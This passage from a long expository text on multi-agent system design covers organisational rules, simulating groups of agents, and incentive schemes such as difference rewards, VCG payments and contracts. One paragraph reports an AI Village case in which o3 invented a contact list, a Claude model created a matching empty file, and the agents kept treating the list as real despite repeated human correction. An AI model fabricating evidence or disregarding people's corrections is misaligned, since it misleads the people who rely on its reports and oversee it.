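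The designer assigns the slots by adding a role, the slot keeper, and adapting the Contract Net. The keeper announces five slots at bay A. Interested agents bid by stating when they can arrive, and the keeper awards the five slots and sends everyone else to bay B. Each award creates a commitment, such as C(keeper, agent 7, agent 7 arrives by nine, agent 7 gets a place at bay A). If agent 7 arrives on time and finds the bay full, the keeper is at fault. If agent 7 is late, the keeper owes it nothing. Agent 7 can also pass its claim to agent 3, which leaves the number of slots unchanged.

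The keeper has to count the slots in use and award one in a single step. If two copies of the keeper each counted four and then awarded one, six agents would hold slots. The AWS outage involved a similar gap between checking and acting.

The organisational model MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced in 2002, divides such a specification into three parts. The structural part covers roles, groups and the links between them, such as who has authority over whom. It can also limit how many agents fill a role, so the designer could write the safety rule here by allowing at most five agents in the role "unloader at bay A". The functional part breaks the group's goal into smaller goals, puts them in order and bundles them into missions. In the yard, the group first assigns slots and then unloads at both bays in parallel.

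The deontic part, which deals with duties and permissions, connects roles to missions. The keeper must assign slots, each delivery agent must unload at its own slot, and delivery agents may swap slots but don't have to. Keeping duties separate from the plan makes some changes easy. If the owner wanted the delivery agents to take turns assigning slots, the designer could change the duties and leave the morning's plan as it was.

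### Who makes the agents obey

When designers divide work by role, every agent may do its own job while none is responsible for a goal of the whole system. Zambonelli, Jennings and colleagues give the example of ensuring that each paper gets three reviews from referees at three different institutions. A referee can promise to write a good review but can't make sure that two people elsewhere write one too. The first version of Gaia had no good way to represent such a goal because its analysis recorded only roles and the interactions between them, which its creators came to see as a serious limitation.

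The later version of Gaia treats organisational rules as responsibilities of the organisation as a whole. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli, in *Experiencing AUML in the Gaia Methodology*, divide these rules into safety and liveness rules, like those of a role. This ensures that someone writes the goal down, but not that anyone pursues it, because an organisation can act only through a program or person.

In a closed system this may not matter much, since the same team can build the rules into every agent. In an open system, an agent's owner can leave them out and often has a reason to. With five agents at each bay, an agent at bay B waits 10 minutes. If it ignored its slot and drove to bay A, it would be the sixth agent there and wait only 6 minutes. The group's total would rise by just one minute, from 75 to 76. But the agents still at bay B have a similar incentive to switch, and if they all do,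 the total returns to 100. The outcome the designer specified isn't an equilibrium, so the system needs some way to keep agents from switching.

DeLoach holds that the organisation should enforce its rules through tasks that belong to the organisation and not to any of its agents. One way to do this is to make agents interact only through a shared medium, such as a message system, with the rules programmed into it, so that a message that breaks a rule never arrives. Zambonelli and colleagues describe Fishmarket, a system for auctions among software agents, where each participant sends all its messages through its own controller agent. The controller makes the participant keep to the conventions of the auction.

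Researchers who worked on Fishmarket and its successors generalised this into the electronic institution. Its designer divides the activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and specifies which roles can take part in each scene and which messages they can send at each point. Further rules govern how agents move between scenes and what obligations they take with them. For example, a buyer who has won an auction might be unable to leave before paying. The institution can be designed without knowledge of an agent's internal code, because it controls only what the agent does in public. In the yard, the equivalent is a barrier at bay A that opens only for agents with a slot, which prevents the agents at bay B from cheating even though they still have an incentive to.

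This takes away some of the agents' freedom. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues criticise ISLANDER, a tool for designing electronic institutions, for fixing interactions so rigidly that agents have no room for autonomous behaviour. They prefer to have agents negotiate contracts about how they will fill their roles, with the organisation checking whether they comply. Agents can then find better ways of doing the job, but the organisation will probably discover some violations only after the damage is done. Preventing violations seems better where a single one would do serious harm, and contracts seem better where the designer can't foresee much of the work.

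They also want designers to keep the rules on record in the running system. One of their examples is allocating organs for transplant, where national and international regulations change over time and sometimes conflict. If a regulation is reflected only in past design decisions, it is very hard to find everything that needs changing when the law does.

An electronic institution can control only what passes through it. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli would forbid bidders in an English auction from dealing directly with the seller, in case they collude to push up the price. A marketplace can block such messages on its own system, but it can't stop the owners of two agents from phoning each other. An institution also can't easily judge quality, so a careless review in the right format still counts as one of the three.

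### Written procedures for language-model teams

Specification became popular again with language models, partly because anyone could now write a role in plain English. MetaGPT, which Sirui Hong and colleagues introduced in 2023, organised copies of a language model like a small software company, with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The developers gave the system standard operating procedures that fixed the order of work and required most roles to hand over a structured document, such as a list of requirements or a design, instead of chatting freely. The agents published their documents to a shared pool, and each picked out the ones relevant to its role.

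Most of MetaGPT's design has a counterpart in Gaia. The order of work is a liveness rule, and the document formats serve many of the purposes of protocol definitions. MetaGPT did well on the coding tests of 2023, but the models of that time were so much weaker than today's that its results are weak evidence about whether current models need the same procedures.

More recent work has focused largely on communication standards. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task and track whether the task is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or rejected. These statuses resemble FIPA's replies from 25 years earlier. The main additions are practical, such as ways for agents to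 find each other, prove who they are and handle long jobs over ordinary web connections. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, from 2024, standardizes how an agent connects to its tools.

Neither protocol replaces organisational rules. An agent's card can list unloading goods as a skill, but a limit of five agents at bay A applies to the group, so whoever sets up the team still has to add it.

Organisational models have also been used in training. In 2025, Julien Soulé and colleagues combined MOISE+ with multi-agent reinforcement learning in a framework called MOISE+MARL. Designers can use roles to restrict what agents do while they learn, and missions to steer them towards particular goals. The framework also looks for implicit roles and goals in the behaviour of trained agents, which could be useful when a team has developed a division of labour that nobody specified.

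Designers of language-model teams can enforce a rule through the prompt or through the harness around the model. A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and the same is true of appointing one agent as safety lead or giving the team a safety document. A rule in the harness, such as the file lock on tasks in Anthropic's coding teams, is more like Fishmarket's controllers because it relies less on the model's compliance. The lead agent's review of plans in those teams is a formality, so a designer who needs a real review has to build one.

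## The case for simulating the group first

A designer can write a rule that at most five agents use bay A and still not know how the yard will run on a morning when half the agents arrive late. One way to find out is to simulate the whole group before doing most of the detailed design.

### A design as a hypothesis

In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004), Bruce Edmonds and Joanna Bryson argue that a design is a hypothesis about how a system will behave, and that the designer has to test it by experiment. The design is the sensible hypothesis to start from, but in a complex system it is likely to be wrong.

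Part of their case is a proof that no general procedure can check whether a program meets its specification. The rest is that, in real systems, software from different programmers interacts and people adapt to whatever an engineer installs. A fraud detection system, for example, changes the kind of fraud that people attempt, and so makes its designers' written goals out of date.

Edmonds and Bryson criticise Wooldridge and Jennings, two of Gaia's creators, for advising designers to use no more than about ten agents and not to make them too complex or let them communicate too much. Following this advice keeps a system easy to analyse, but rules out many of the settings where people would want one. The criticism is less fair to the later version of Gaia, which covers open systems, though most of the work in that version is still design.

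They want developers to put much more effort into testing, redundancy and adaptability. But an agent adaptable enough to cope with unforeseen situations can usually also behave in ways its designer didn't foresee.

Without proofs, developers need another basis for reusing each other's agents. Edmonds and Bryson propose that reusable code should come with testable claims about its behaviour. Anyone can check a claim by rerunning the code and comparing the output with the prediction. The claim should be specific enough that the code is unlikely to satisfy it by luck. It should also come with a record of the tests so far, including the parameter ranges, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results.

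Their example is a genetic algorithm, a search program that repeatedly selects and mutates the best of many candidate solutions. A claim about it might give the probability of finding the answer within a certain number of generations, for random problems of a given size, with a given population and a mutation rate of 10%. A developer who needs a higher mutation rate can see that nobody has tested it, and can run the missing tests or choose other code. For multi-agent systems, the claims would have to cover groups as well as single agents.

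### The design loop

Researchers on self-organising systems turned this attitude into a procedure. Tom De Wolf and Tom Holvoet built simulation into an ordinary software development process, while Luca Gardelli, Mirko Viroli and Andrea Omicini organised early design around modelling, simulation and tuning. Their methods differ in detail but share roughly the same loop:

1. State the property that the whole group should have, in a form that someone can measure.
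2. Choose local rules for the individual agents.
3. Simulate the group many times.
4. Sweep the parameters, which means repeating the simulation across a range of values for each adjustable number in the rules.
5. Revise the rules and simulate again until the group has the property.
6. Only then build the real system.

The second step is difficult because the designer wants a result for the group but can only write rules for its members. *Methodological Guidelines for Engineering Self-organization and Emergence* (Noël and Zambonelli, 2015) discusses robots that search an unknown building for victims. Several robots must gather to secure each victim, and no robot can communicate across the whole building. It isn't clear how to translate "search efficiently and secure everyone" into instructions for one robot.

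Noël and Zambonelli advise modeling the software on the problem. Each robot gets one agent, with the abilities the robot has and no others, and the agent bases its decisions only on things that exist in the problem, such as victims and unexplored areas. A robot that detects a victim sends a message to the robots within range, which pass it on. A robot with nothing useful in view heads to where others have reported a need. This narrows the choice of rules considerably, but Noël and Zambonelli don't claim to settle how a robot should choose between a nearby area to explore and a distant victim. Simulation is one way to compare the options.

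### Tuning the loading bays

The loop is easy to follow in the yard with two equal bays, where each agent takes x minutes if x agents use its bay. The designer wants an even split, which takes the group a total of 50 minutes an hour. When every agent followed the last report, all ten moved back and forth between the bays together. Suppose instead that each agent at the longer queue switches with probability p, and the others stay where they are. If the queues are equal, nobody moves.

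The designer has to choose p. If all ten agents start at one bay, p = 0.5 works well, because on average five of them move and the split becomes even. But if the split is 6–4, the same p moves three of the six on average, which overshoots to 3–7 and raises the group's total from 52 minutes to 58. A much smaller p avoids the overshoot but takes a long time to clear a 10–0 queue.

So the designer tries several values. In each run in the table, all ten agents start at one bay and decide once an hour. Extra waiting is the group's waiting time beyond 50 minutes an hour, added up from the second hour until the split is even. The first hour is left out because the group waits 100 minutes in it under any rule.

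| Chance that an agent at the longer queue switches | Average extra waiting | Average hours until the split is even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 minutes | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 38 minutes | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 24 minutes | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 27 minutes | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 47 minutes | 5.9 |
| Half the gap between the queues, divided by the longer queue | 9 minutes | 3.0 |

Of the fixed values, 0.3 does best, although neither the 10–0 case nor the 6–4 case points to it. The revised rule in the last row gives a probability of 1/2 at 10–0 and 1/6 at 6–4, so the expected result is an even split from any starting point. It cuts the extra waiting by more than half, but agents need to know the length of both queues, not just which is longer.

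With ten identical agents, the designer can calculate these averages exactly. In a yard with a hundred agents, uneven arrivals and late reports, the designer would probably have to estimate them from repeated runs. It would also be worth checking what happens if one agent never moves, or if there are twelve agents instead of ten. Under Edmonds and Bryson's proposal, the designer would publish the rule with these results and state that the results cover only two equal bays.

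### People and machines in one model

Many systems also include people, whose habits the designer didn't choose. Brahms, a simulation environment that NASA researchers helped develop, models work practice, which is what people actually do at work rather than what the official procedure requires. A Brahms model can include where people are, what they notice and how they use their equipment. *Modeling and Simulation for Mission Operations Work System Design* (Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues, 2003) describes using Brahms to design the ground operations for a proposed mission to the Moon.

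Engineers can also use agents from a Brahms simulation in a real system. One NASA team modelled how flight controllers manually exchanged files with the International Space Station. The team then added software agents to the model to do part of the job, and later connected those agents to real mail and file systems. Reusing the agents removes one source of error, because nobody has to rewrite them from a description of the simulation.

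The best-known Brahms model covers the collision of a passenger jet and a cargo plane over Überlingen in southern Germany on July 1, 2002, which killed all 71 people on board. Both planes carried a collision-avoidance device, which detects nearby aircraft and coordinates the crews' moves so that one climbs and the other descends. The passenger jet's device signalled a climb, but the air traffic controller ordered the crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew followed their device and descended too.

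The devices worked as their designers intended, and the controller's order would have made sense if the devices had not been there. The controller, who was covering two workstations alone, couldn't see what the devices had signalled. Testing the devices and the controller's procedure separately could easily have missed the conflict.

*Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) generalises the people, equipment and events of that night into a model in which the real accident is one of many possible configurations. Researchers can change circumstances such as the controller's workload and see how the sequence of events changes. Timing is especially important, because what each person or device does affects what the others notice next. The team built the model with the accident in mind, so reproducing the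 accident is weak evidence that the model could have predicted it. The model is more useful for finding similar situations that could also go wrong.

Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the device if it conflicts with the controller. This is an organisational rule similar to those in Gaia, so simulation can help specification by revealing missing rules.

William Clancey has since made the general case in *Scientific design of complex multi-agent systems*, published in *AI Magazine*. He argues that engineers should verify that automated systems fit how people perceive, reason and act in urgent situations. He considers this necessary to earn consumers' trust and regulators' certification as programs take over jobs like driving cars and delivering packages.

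### Simulators for language-model agents

In older simulations, a programmer had to write every agent's decision rule. Now a language model can make the decisions. Social scientists use these simulated agents to stand in for people, so they have to show that the agents resemble people. Designers of multi-agent systems don't have to show this, because they can simulate the same agents they plan to deploy, but they still need a realistic environment.

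#### Concordia

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind that supports both uses. It borrows its structure from tabletop role-playing games. Each agent describes in ordinary language what it is trying to do, and a separate program called the Game Master decides what happens. The Game Master also tracks quantities such as money or votes, so an agent can't spend money it doesn't have.

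A researcher changes one feature of the agents or their environment and measures the effect. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with new real-world data wherever possible, and varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a prompt, to check that the result holds. Researchers also need to disguise famous games, because the model's training data probably includes many papers about them.

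A 2024 contest used Concordia to test how well agents cooperate in unfamiliar situations (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which had to do things like agree on a pub, haggle over fruit or decide whether to join a strike. In some tests, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, and in others it was a newcomer among agents with their own habits. The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Scores tended to be lower when a situation called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour.

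All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model that is now very outdated, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The results offer a more lasting lesson about overfitting, which means tuning the agents too closely to the practice scenarios. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, and Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting was the cause. A designer who keeps revising the rules until the simulated yard runs smoothly faces the same risk, because the rules may suit only that simulation. It therefore makes sense to hold back some test conditions until the end.

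#### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft released *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, in November 2025 (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). In the experiments, one set of agents shopped for customers and another set represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A shopping agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. A customer gained only if the purchase included everything they had asked for, and gained more if the price was lower.

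When the researchers gave shopping agents the three best matches for each request, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, although the leading commercial models still beat simple strategies such as choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list.

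The agents also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. In a test of this bias, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. In a real market, this would give businesses a strong reason to reply faster and little reason to offer a better meal or a lower price.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that these problems make each other worse. An agent with a long list talks to more businesses that don't suit the customer, so its first offer is more likely to be poor, and it tends to accept that offer. If so, a designer could improve results without changing the agents, perhaps by having the market hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together. The simulator makes that kind of change easy to try. Newer models may well have less of this bias, and a designer can check by rerunning the same market.

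#### A town of 100 agents

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, September 2026) ran much longer simulations, with 100 language-model agents in a simulated lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set their prices and wages. The software accounted for every rupee, so the researchers could trace where money went. They analysed 91 runs, most covering two simulated weeks.

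About 96% of the agents' economic actions succeeded, but the extra money from tourism mostly stayed with the businesses. In a town with 12 times as many tourist arrivals as a quiet one, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, while total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Wages were 90% of revenue in the quiet town and 20% in the busy one. Agents changed the price of only about 0.3% of menu items in either town.

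Money given directly to the agents didn't circulate either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random, and almost 97% of it was still unspent 13 days later. By two estimates, the agents spent 3% to 4% of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50%.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the agents and how much to the simulator. Owners could change prices but did so only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation also made prices sticky from the start, and they haven't separated the two causes. They didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result. This seems to be a wider problem. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), prices in social simulators built on language models seldom come from a market that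 balances supply and demand.

The length of a simulation matters a great deal. In the town, the agents' wealth ranking had hardly changed after two weeks, with a correlation of 0.96 between the initial and final rankings. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks. A designer who stopped after two weeks might have concluded that the ranking was more or less fixed.

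Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers compared. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but this result comes from only six pairs of runs. A parameter sweep for a language-model team should therefore include the model itself, and a designer should probably repeat the sweep after each model upgrade.

### What to examine before deployment

In August 2026, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute published guidance it had prepared for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the assembled system in the configuration it will run in.

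They first ask designers to look for conditions that make failure more likely. Some of these concern communication, such as agents handing over work in free-form text, which can be misunderstood. Others concern checking, such as when every agent verifies its own work but none compares the final result with what the user asked for. Agents that share a model may share its blind spots. Designers should also look at whether agents can delegate work to each other, and whether they act faster than people can review their actions.

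Testing starts with a few agents and a limited set of actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. Designers add agents and make the setting more realistic as they gain confidence in their safeguards. They also introduce faults on purpose, such as taking an agent offline, delaying a reply, corrupting an intermediate result or making two tools return contradictory answers, and then measure whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. Designers can test human reviewers in the same way, by slipping known errors into the queue of work awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload.

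These tests need to run long enough for problems to develop. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model looking for the list created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A brief test might have caught the invention, but it could hardly have shown how firmly the group would keep believing in the list.

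Simplified tests can also give false reassurance. In an early test for the town study, Regmi and colleagues gave one model only three tools to call, and it had a 100% success rate. The test missed a fault that appeared when the model had the full set, so they advise replaying real requests from the running system.

An organisation can assemble the whole system for testing only if it controls every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that some organisations will lose that control without noticing. A company might build a customer service agent to talk to people, and then find that customers have started sending their own agents. Its designers would do well to test it with some unfamiliar agents, even if they expect only human customers.

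## The case for changing incentives and information

A barrier at bay A stops agents from taking slots that aren't theirs, but they would still gain by getting past it. A designer can instead remove the gain. On this view, the designer leaves the agents themselves unchanged and arranges rewards and information so that each agent serves the group by acting in its own interest.

Changing incentives is a familiar idea from economics. A city can't change how drivers make decisions, but it can charge them for using a busy road. The approach also suits programs that learn from rewards, because their designers have to choose a reward anyway.

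### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked out how to choose such rewards for large groups of learning programs. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they start from a measure of the whole system's performance, G, and look for private rewards that will raise G. They avoid modelling the system in detail because a realistic model of many programs learning at once would be very hard to build, and working backwards from the desired result to the right settings would often be impossible.

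They want each agent's reward to be factored and learnable. A reward is factored if an agent can raise it only by raising G, and learnable if the agent can tell how its own actions affect it. A reward based on each delivery agent's own speed is easy to learn from but isn't factored, which is why bay A fills up. Using G as every agent's reward is factored, but it's hard to learn from in a large group because most changes in G come from what other agents do.

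The difference reward has both properties. If z stands for what all the agents do, agent i receives

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i).

The last term is the result the group would have had if agent i had been absent and everyone else had acted the same. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

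Agent i's choice can't affect the last term, because agent i isn't in it. So if agent i switches from action a to action b while the others stay put, that term cancels:

D_i(b) − D_i(a) = G(b) − G(a).

Any change in agent i's choice that raises D_i therefore raises G by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that the argument works for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on agent i's choice. With nothing subtracted, the reward would still be factored, but it would be G with all its noise.

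In the yard with unequal bays, G is the group's total waiting time with a minus sign. If x of the ten agents use bay A, the total is x² + 10(10 − x) minutes. Without one of the agents at bay A, it would be (x − 1)² + 10(10 − x). The difference is

x² − (x − 1)² = 2x − 1.

So the difference reward penalizes an agent at bay A by 2x − 1 minutes, although the agent waits only x minutes. The extra x − 1 minutes are the delay it causes, one minute for each other agent at the bay. An agent at bay B delays nobody, so its penalty is its own 10-minute wait.

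The fifth agent's wait at bay A plus its charge for delaying others comes to 9, which is less than the 10 at bay B, so it stays. A sixth agent would wait 4 minutes less at bay A than at bay B, but its charge would be 5, bringing its total to 11, so it prefers bay B. The group therefore settles at x = 5, where the total wait is 75 minutes, the lowest possible.

The difference reward is also much easier to learn from. Suppose the firm runs a hundred such yards, and the agents are still experimenting, each going to bay A two times in three. On average, an agent that picks bay A uses up 3 more minutes of the group's time than if it had picked bay B. If its reward is G for the whole firm, everyone else's choices move that reward by about 54 minutes in either direction. The agent would have to try each bay roughly 2,600 times before the 3-minute difference reached two standard errors. With the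 difference reward, it would need only a handful of tries. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this is because an agent affects only the resource it chose, so the terms for all the others cancel.

Wolpert, Tumer and Kevin Wheeler tested this in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, using a simulated bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Agents learned far faster from a difference reward than from G.

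The guarantee covers only one agent changing its action at a time. If a jammed door takes two agents to lift and nobody is lifting, an agent that tries alone loses time, so each agent may stay away even though the group would gain if two helped. Difference rewards don't fix delayed signals either. If all ten agents respond to the same old report at once, they can still move from bay to bay together.

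### Payments for agents that may lie

The designer could calculate the charges in the yard because a minute counted the same for every agent. Suppose instead that the agents belong to different firms, and some carry fresh fish while others carry bricks. The designer wants to give the five slots at bay A to the agents that value them most, but only each agent knows how much a slot is worth to it, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

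Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such problems. It starts from the outcome the designer wants and works back to rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. Its best-known general solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, named after three economists. Each agent reports how much it values each outcome, and the designer picks the outcome with the highest total. Agent i then pays

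(the best total the others could get without i) − (the total the others get with i).

Say the ten agents value a slot at bay A at $20, $18, $15, $12, $11, $8, $7, $5, $3 and $1. The first five win. If any one of them had stayed away, the $8 agent would have won a slot, so each winner pays $8.

An agent's report affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays if it does. The $11 agent would still pay $8 if it reported $50, and would miss a good deal if it reported $6. The $7 agent could win by reporting $13, but it would displace the $11 agent and have to pay $11. Each agent therefore does best by reporting its true value, whatever the others report.

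*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the VCG payment and the difference reward as two uses of one formula. Both reduce an agent's payoff by the loss it causes everyone else, measured against a baseline it can't influence. They differ only in how they treat the other agents when one is removed. The difference reward keeps the others' actions fixed, while the VCG calculation lets them adjust, as when the $8 agent takes the empty slot.

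VCG payments protect against an agent that lies alone, but not against agents that lie together. If one firm owned both the $11 and $8 agents, it could have the $8 agent report nothing, and every winner would then pay only $7.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) uses auctions to assign work in teams of language-model agents. The agents bid to carry out the next step of a job, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner then earns what the following agent pays for the result. In theory, the prices of even the earliest steps reflect the value of the finished job, so an agent that maximises its own profit also helps the whole workflow. But the theory assumes that identical copies of an agent compete for every step and that each agent considers only the current sale. Teams of different models do not meet the first assumption, so experiments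 are needed to show whether the auction still works for them.

### Contracts between agents

Agents can also set the incentives themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one learning agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto it. If none does, the agents can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

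The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents lose 1 point each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector gives the other agent 1.5 points. If only one defects, both now lose 1.5, so each agent does half a point better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both gain by signing, because they lose 1 point each instead of 2.

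A contract would also work in the yard. Suppose each agent at bay A pays the equivalent of 2.5 minutes into a pot, which the agents at bay B share equally. With five agents at each bay, those at A wait 5 minutes and pay 2.5, while those at B wait 10 and receive 2.5, so every agent ends up with the equivalent of a 7.5-minute wait. No agent gains by switching bays, and all ten are better off than when they each waited 10 minutes at bay A.

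Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts lead to the highest possible total reward for the group in every equilibrium without empty threats. The proof assumes a wide enough choice of contracts, a single proposer and agents that can observe the full state of the game. They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but agents earn rewards only for eating apples. The contracts let the other agents pay whoever cleans the river for each piece of rubbish removed. In another, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it through.

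The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts to learn how much each contract was worth, and then learned which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, groups trained this way almost always did at least as well as a single program controlling every agent. They also beat agents that had trained separately, except in a two-agent game with so much food that the agents had little reason to compete.

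This approach had two serious limitations. In theory, the proposer keeps the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract, and letting several agents propose can remove the guarantee of a good combined outcome. The researchers also designed the contracts by hand, so an agent chose little more than a price. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addressed part of this problem in 2024 with a framework in which a separate principal learns a series of contracts to guide an agent through a longer task.

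Language models can draft their own contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation by having six models play four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
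|---|---|
| One round, no support | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 0.70 |
| A contract that the agents propose and vote on | 0.80 |

The theory doesn't predict this ranking, since each type of arrangement can support full cooperation in equilibrium. The differences seem to come from how well the models used the arrangements. In a simulated population where better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones, contracts, mediators and repetition all scored at least 0.99. However, rejecting every contract and defecting is also an equilibrium, so contracts don't guarantee cooperation.

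The form of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of coloured tiles, using up a chip of the same colour for each tile. On many boards they needed each other's chips. Contracts written so that software could enforce them raised the copies' joint score from 77% of the maximum to 89%.

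On boards where each agent needed the other, agents did worse with contracts written in ordinary language than with no contract. A judge model interpreted these contracts as the game went on. Both agents finished 46% of the time with an ordinary-language contract, 61% without a contract and 79% with an enforceable one. Contracts of both types usually covered too few tiles, so the agents still had to trade. With an ordinary-language contract they traded less, often citing the contract as a reason not to. The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind current ones, which may draft better contracts.

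### Choosing who observes whom

A designer who can't change the rewards may still control what agents see. Ilami and Heydari tested this with ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The agents played six games of 20 rounds each and couldn't send messages. Each agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result, such as how many agents had gone to a bar.

The researchers then added observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its rewards. Ten agents have 90 possible links, and they tried seven amounts from 0 to 90, placing the links at random. They ran each condition 12 times. The scores below give slightly more weight to early rounds and are comparable only within a row.

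| Game | The choice each agent faces | Group score, no links | Group score, all 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe reward, or pay to try an unknown option that is in fact better | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | Pick a number, so that all ten add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | Take a sure 12 points, or get 20 if all ten agents join in | 2,082 | 2,408 |
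| Public goods | Keep a token, or give it up so that every agent gets half a token | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | Keep tokens, or fund a project that pays nothing until it reaches a hidden total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Stay home for 1 point, or go out for 10 if fewer than seven go and −2 otherwise | 192 | 125 |

In the first three games, the choices that attract an individual agent are broadly good for the group, and more observation helped or made no clear difference. The trend in the stag hunt was not statistically significant. In the last three, private and group interests conflict, and more observation tended to hurt. Full observation cut the group's score by 41% in the public goods game and by 35% in the bar game.

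This happens because observation makes the agents' choices depend on one another. Ilami and Heydari checked this by comparing each agent's changes of action with what the peers it could and couldn't see had just done. In five of the games, agents moved towards the actions of peers they could see. In the public goods game, this mainly spread low contributions. In the bar game, agents moved away from those peers' actions, much as the delivery agents all abandon whichever bay was crowded an hour ago.

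In the threshold game, the score didn't fall steadily as links were added. It fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and then dropped to its minimum with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation both spread free-riding and helped the agents coordinate on reaching the threshold. A designer therefore can't assume that the harm will shrink in proportion to the information removed.

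They also compared four ways to arrange 40 links:

- a hub network, in which a few agents have most of the links;
- a regular network, in which all agents have the same number;
- an expander, which mixes the whole group well;
- a barbell, with two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge.

How the agents were linked made little difference when their interests agreed. When their interests conflicted, the barbell network always did worst, scoring 13% to 33% below the hub, the best of the networks. This is surprising because tight clusters protect cooperators from free-riders in many models of human cooperation. Here, agents may have settled into bad habits inside each cluster, with too little contact across the bridge to correct them. Even the hub scored slightly below having no links in these three games, so it seems worth considering how much information agents share before considering how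 to link them.

With three games of each kind, a split this clean would arise by chance one time in 20. Only one of the six games involves crowding. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere. Above all, the results come from a single small, very outdated model. They are good evidence that more visibility can harm a group, but only a weak guide to how much it would harm a team of current models.

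### What the designer has to know

Difference rewards depend on choosing the right system-wide objective, G. If the yard's owner measures waiting time but not damaged goods, the agents will learn to hurry and drop things, and a clean reward signal will make them learn this faster.

The designer also has to know what would have happened without each agent. In the yard, this takes one subtraction. It is much harder when three language-model agents write a report together, because the third agent would have written something else without the second. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a developer has to either rerun the task without the agent or use a model to estimate the result.

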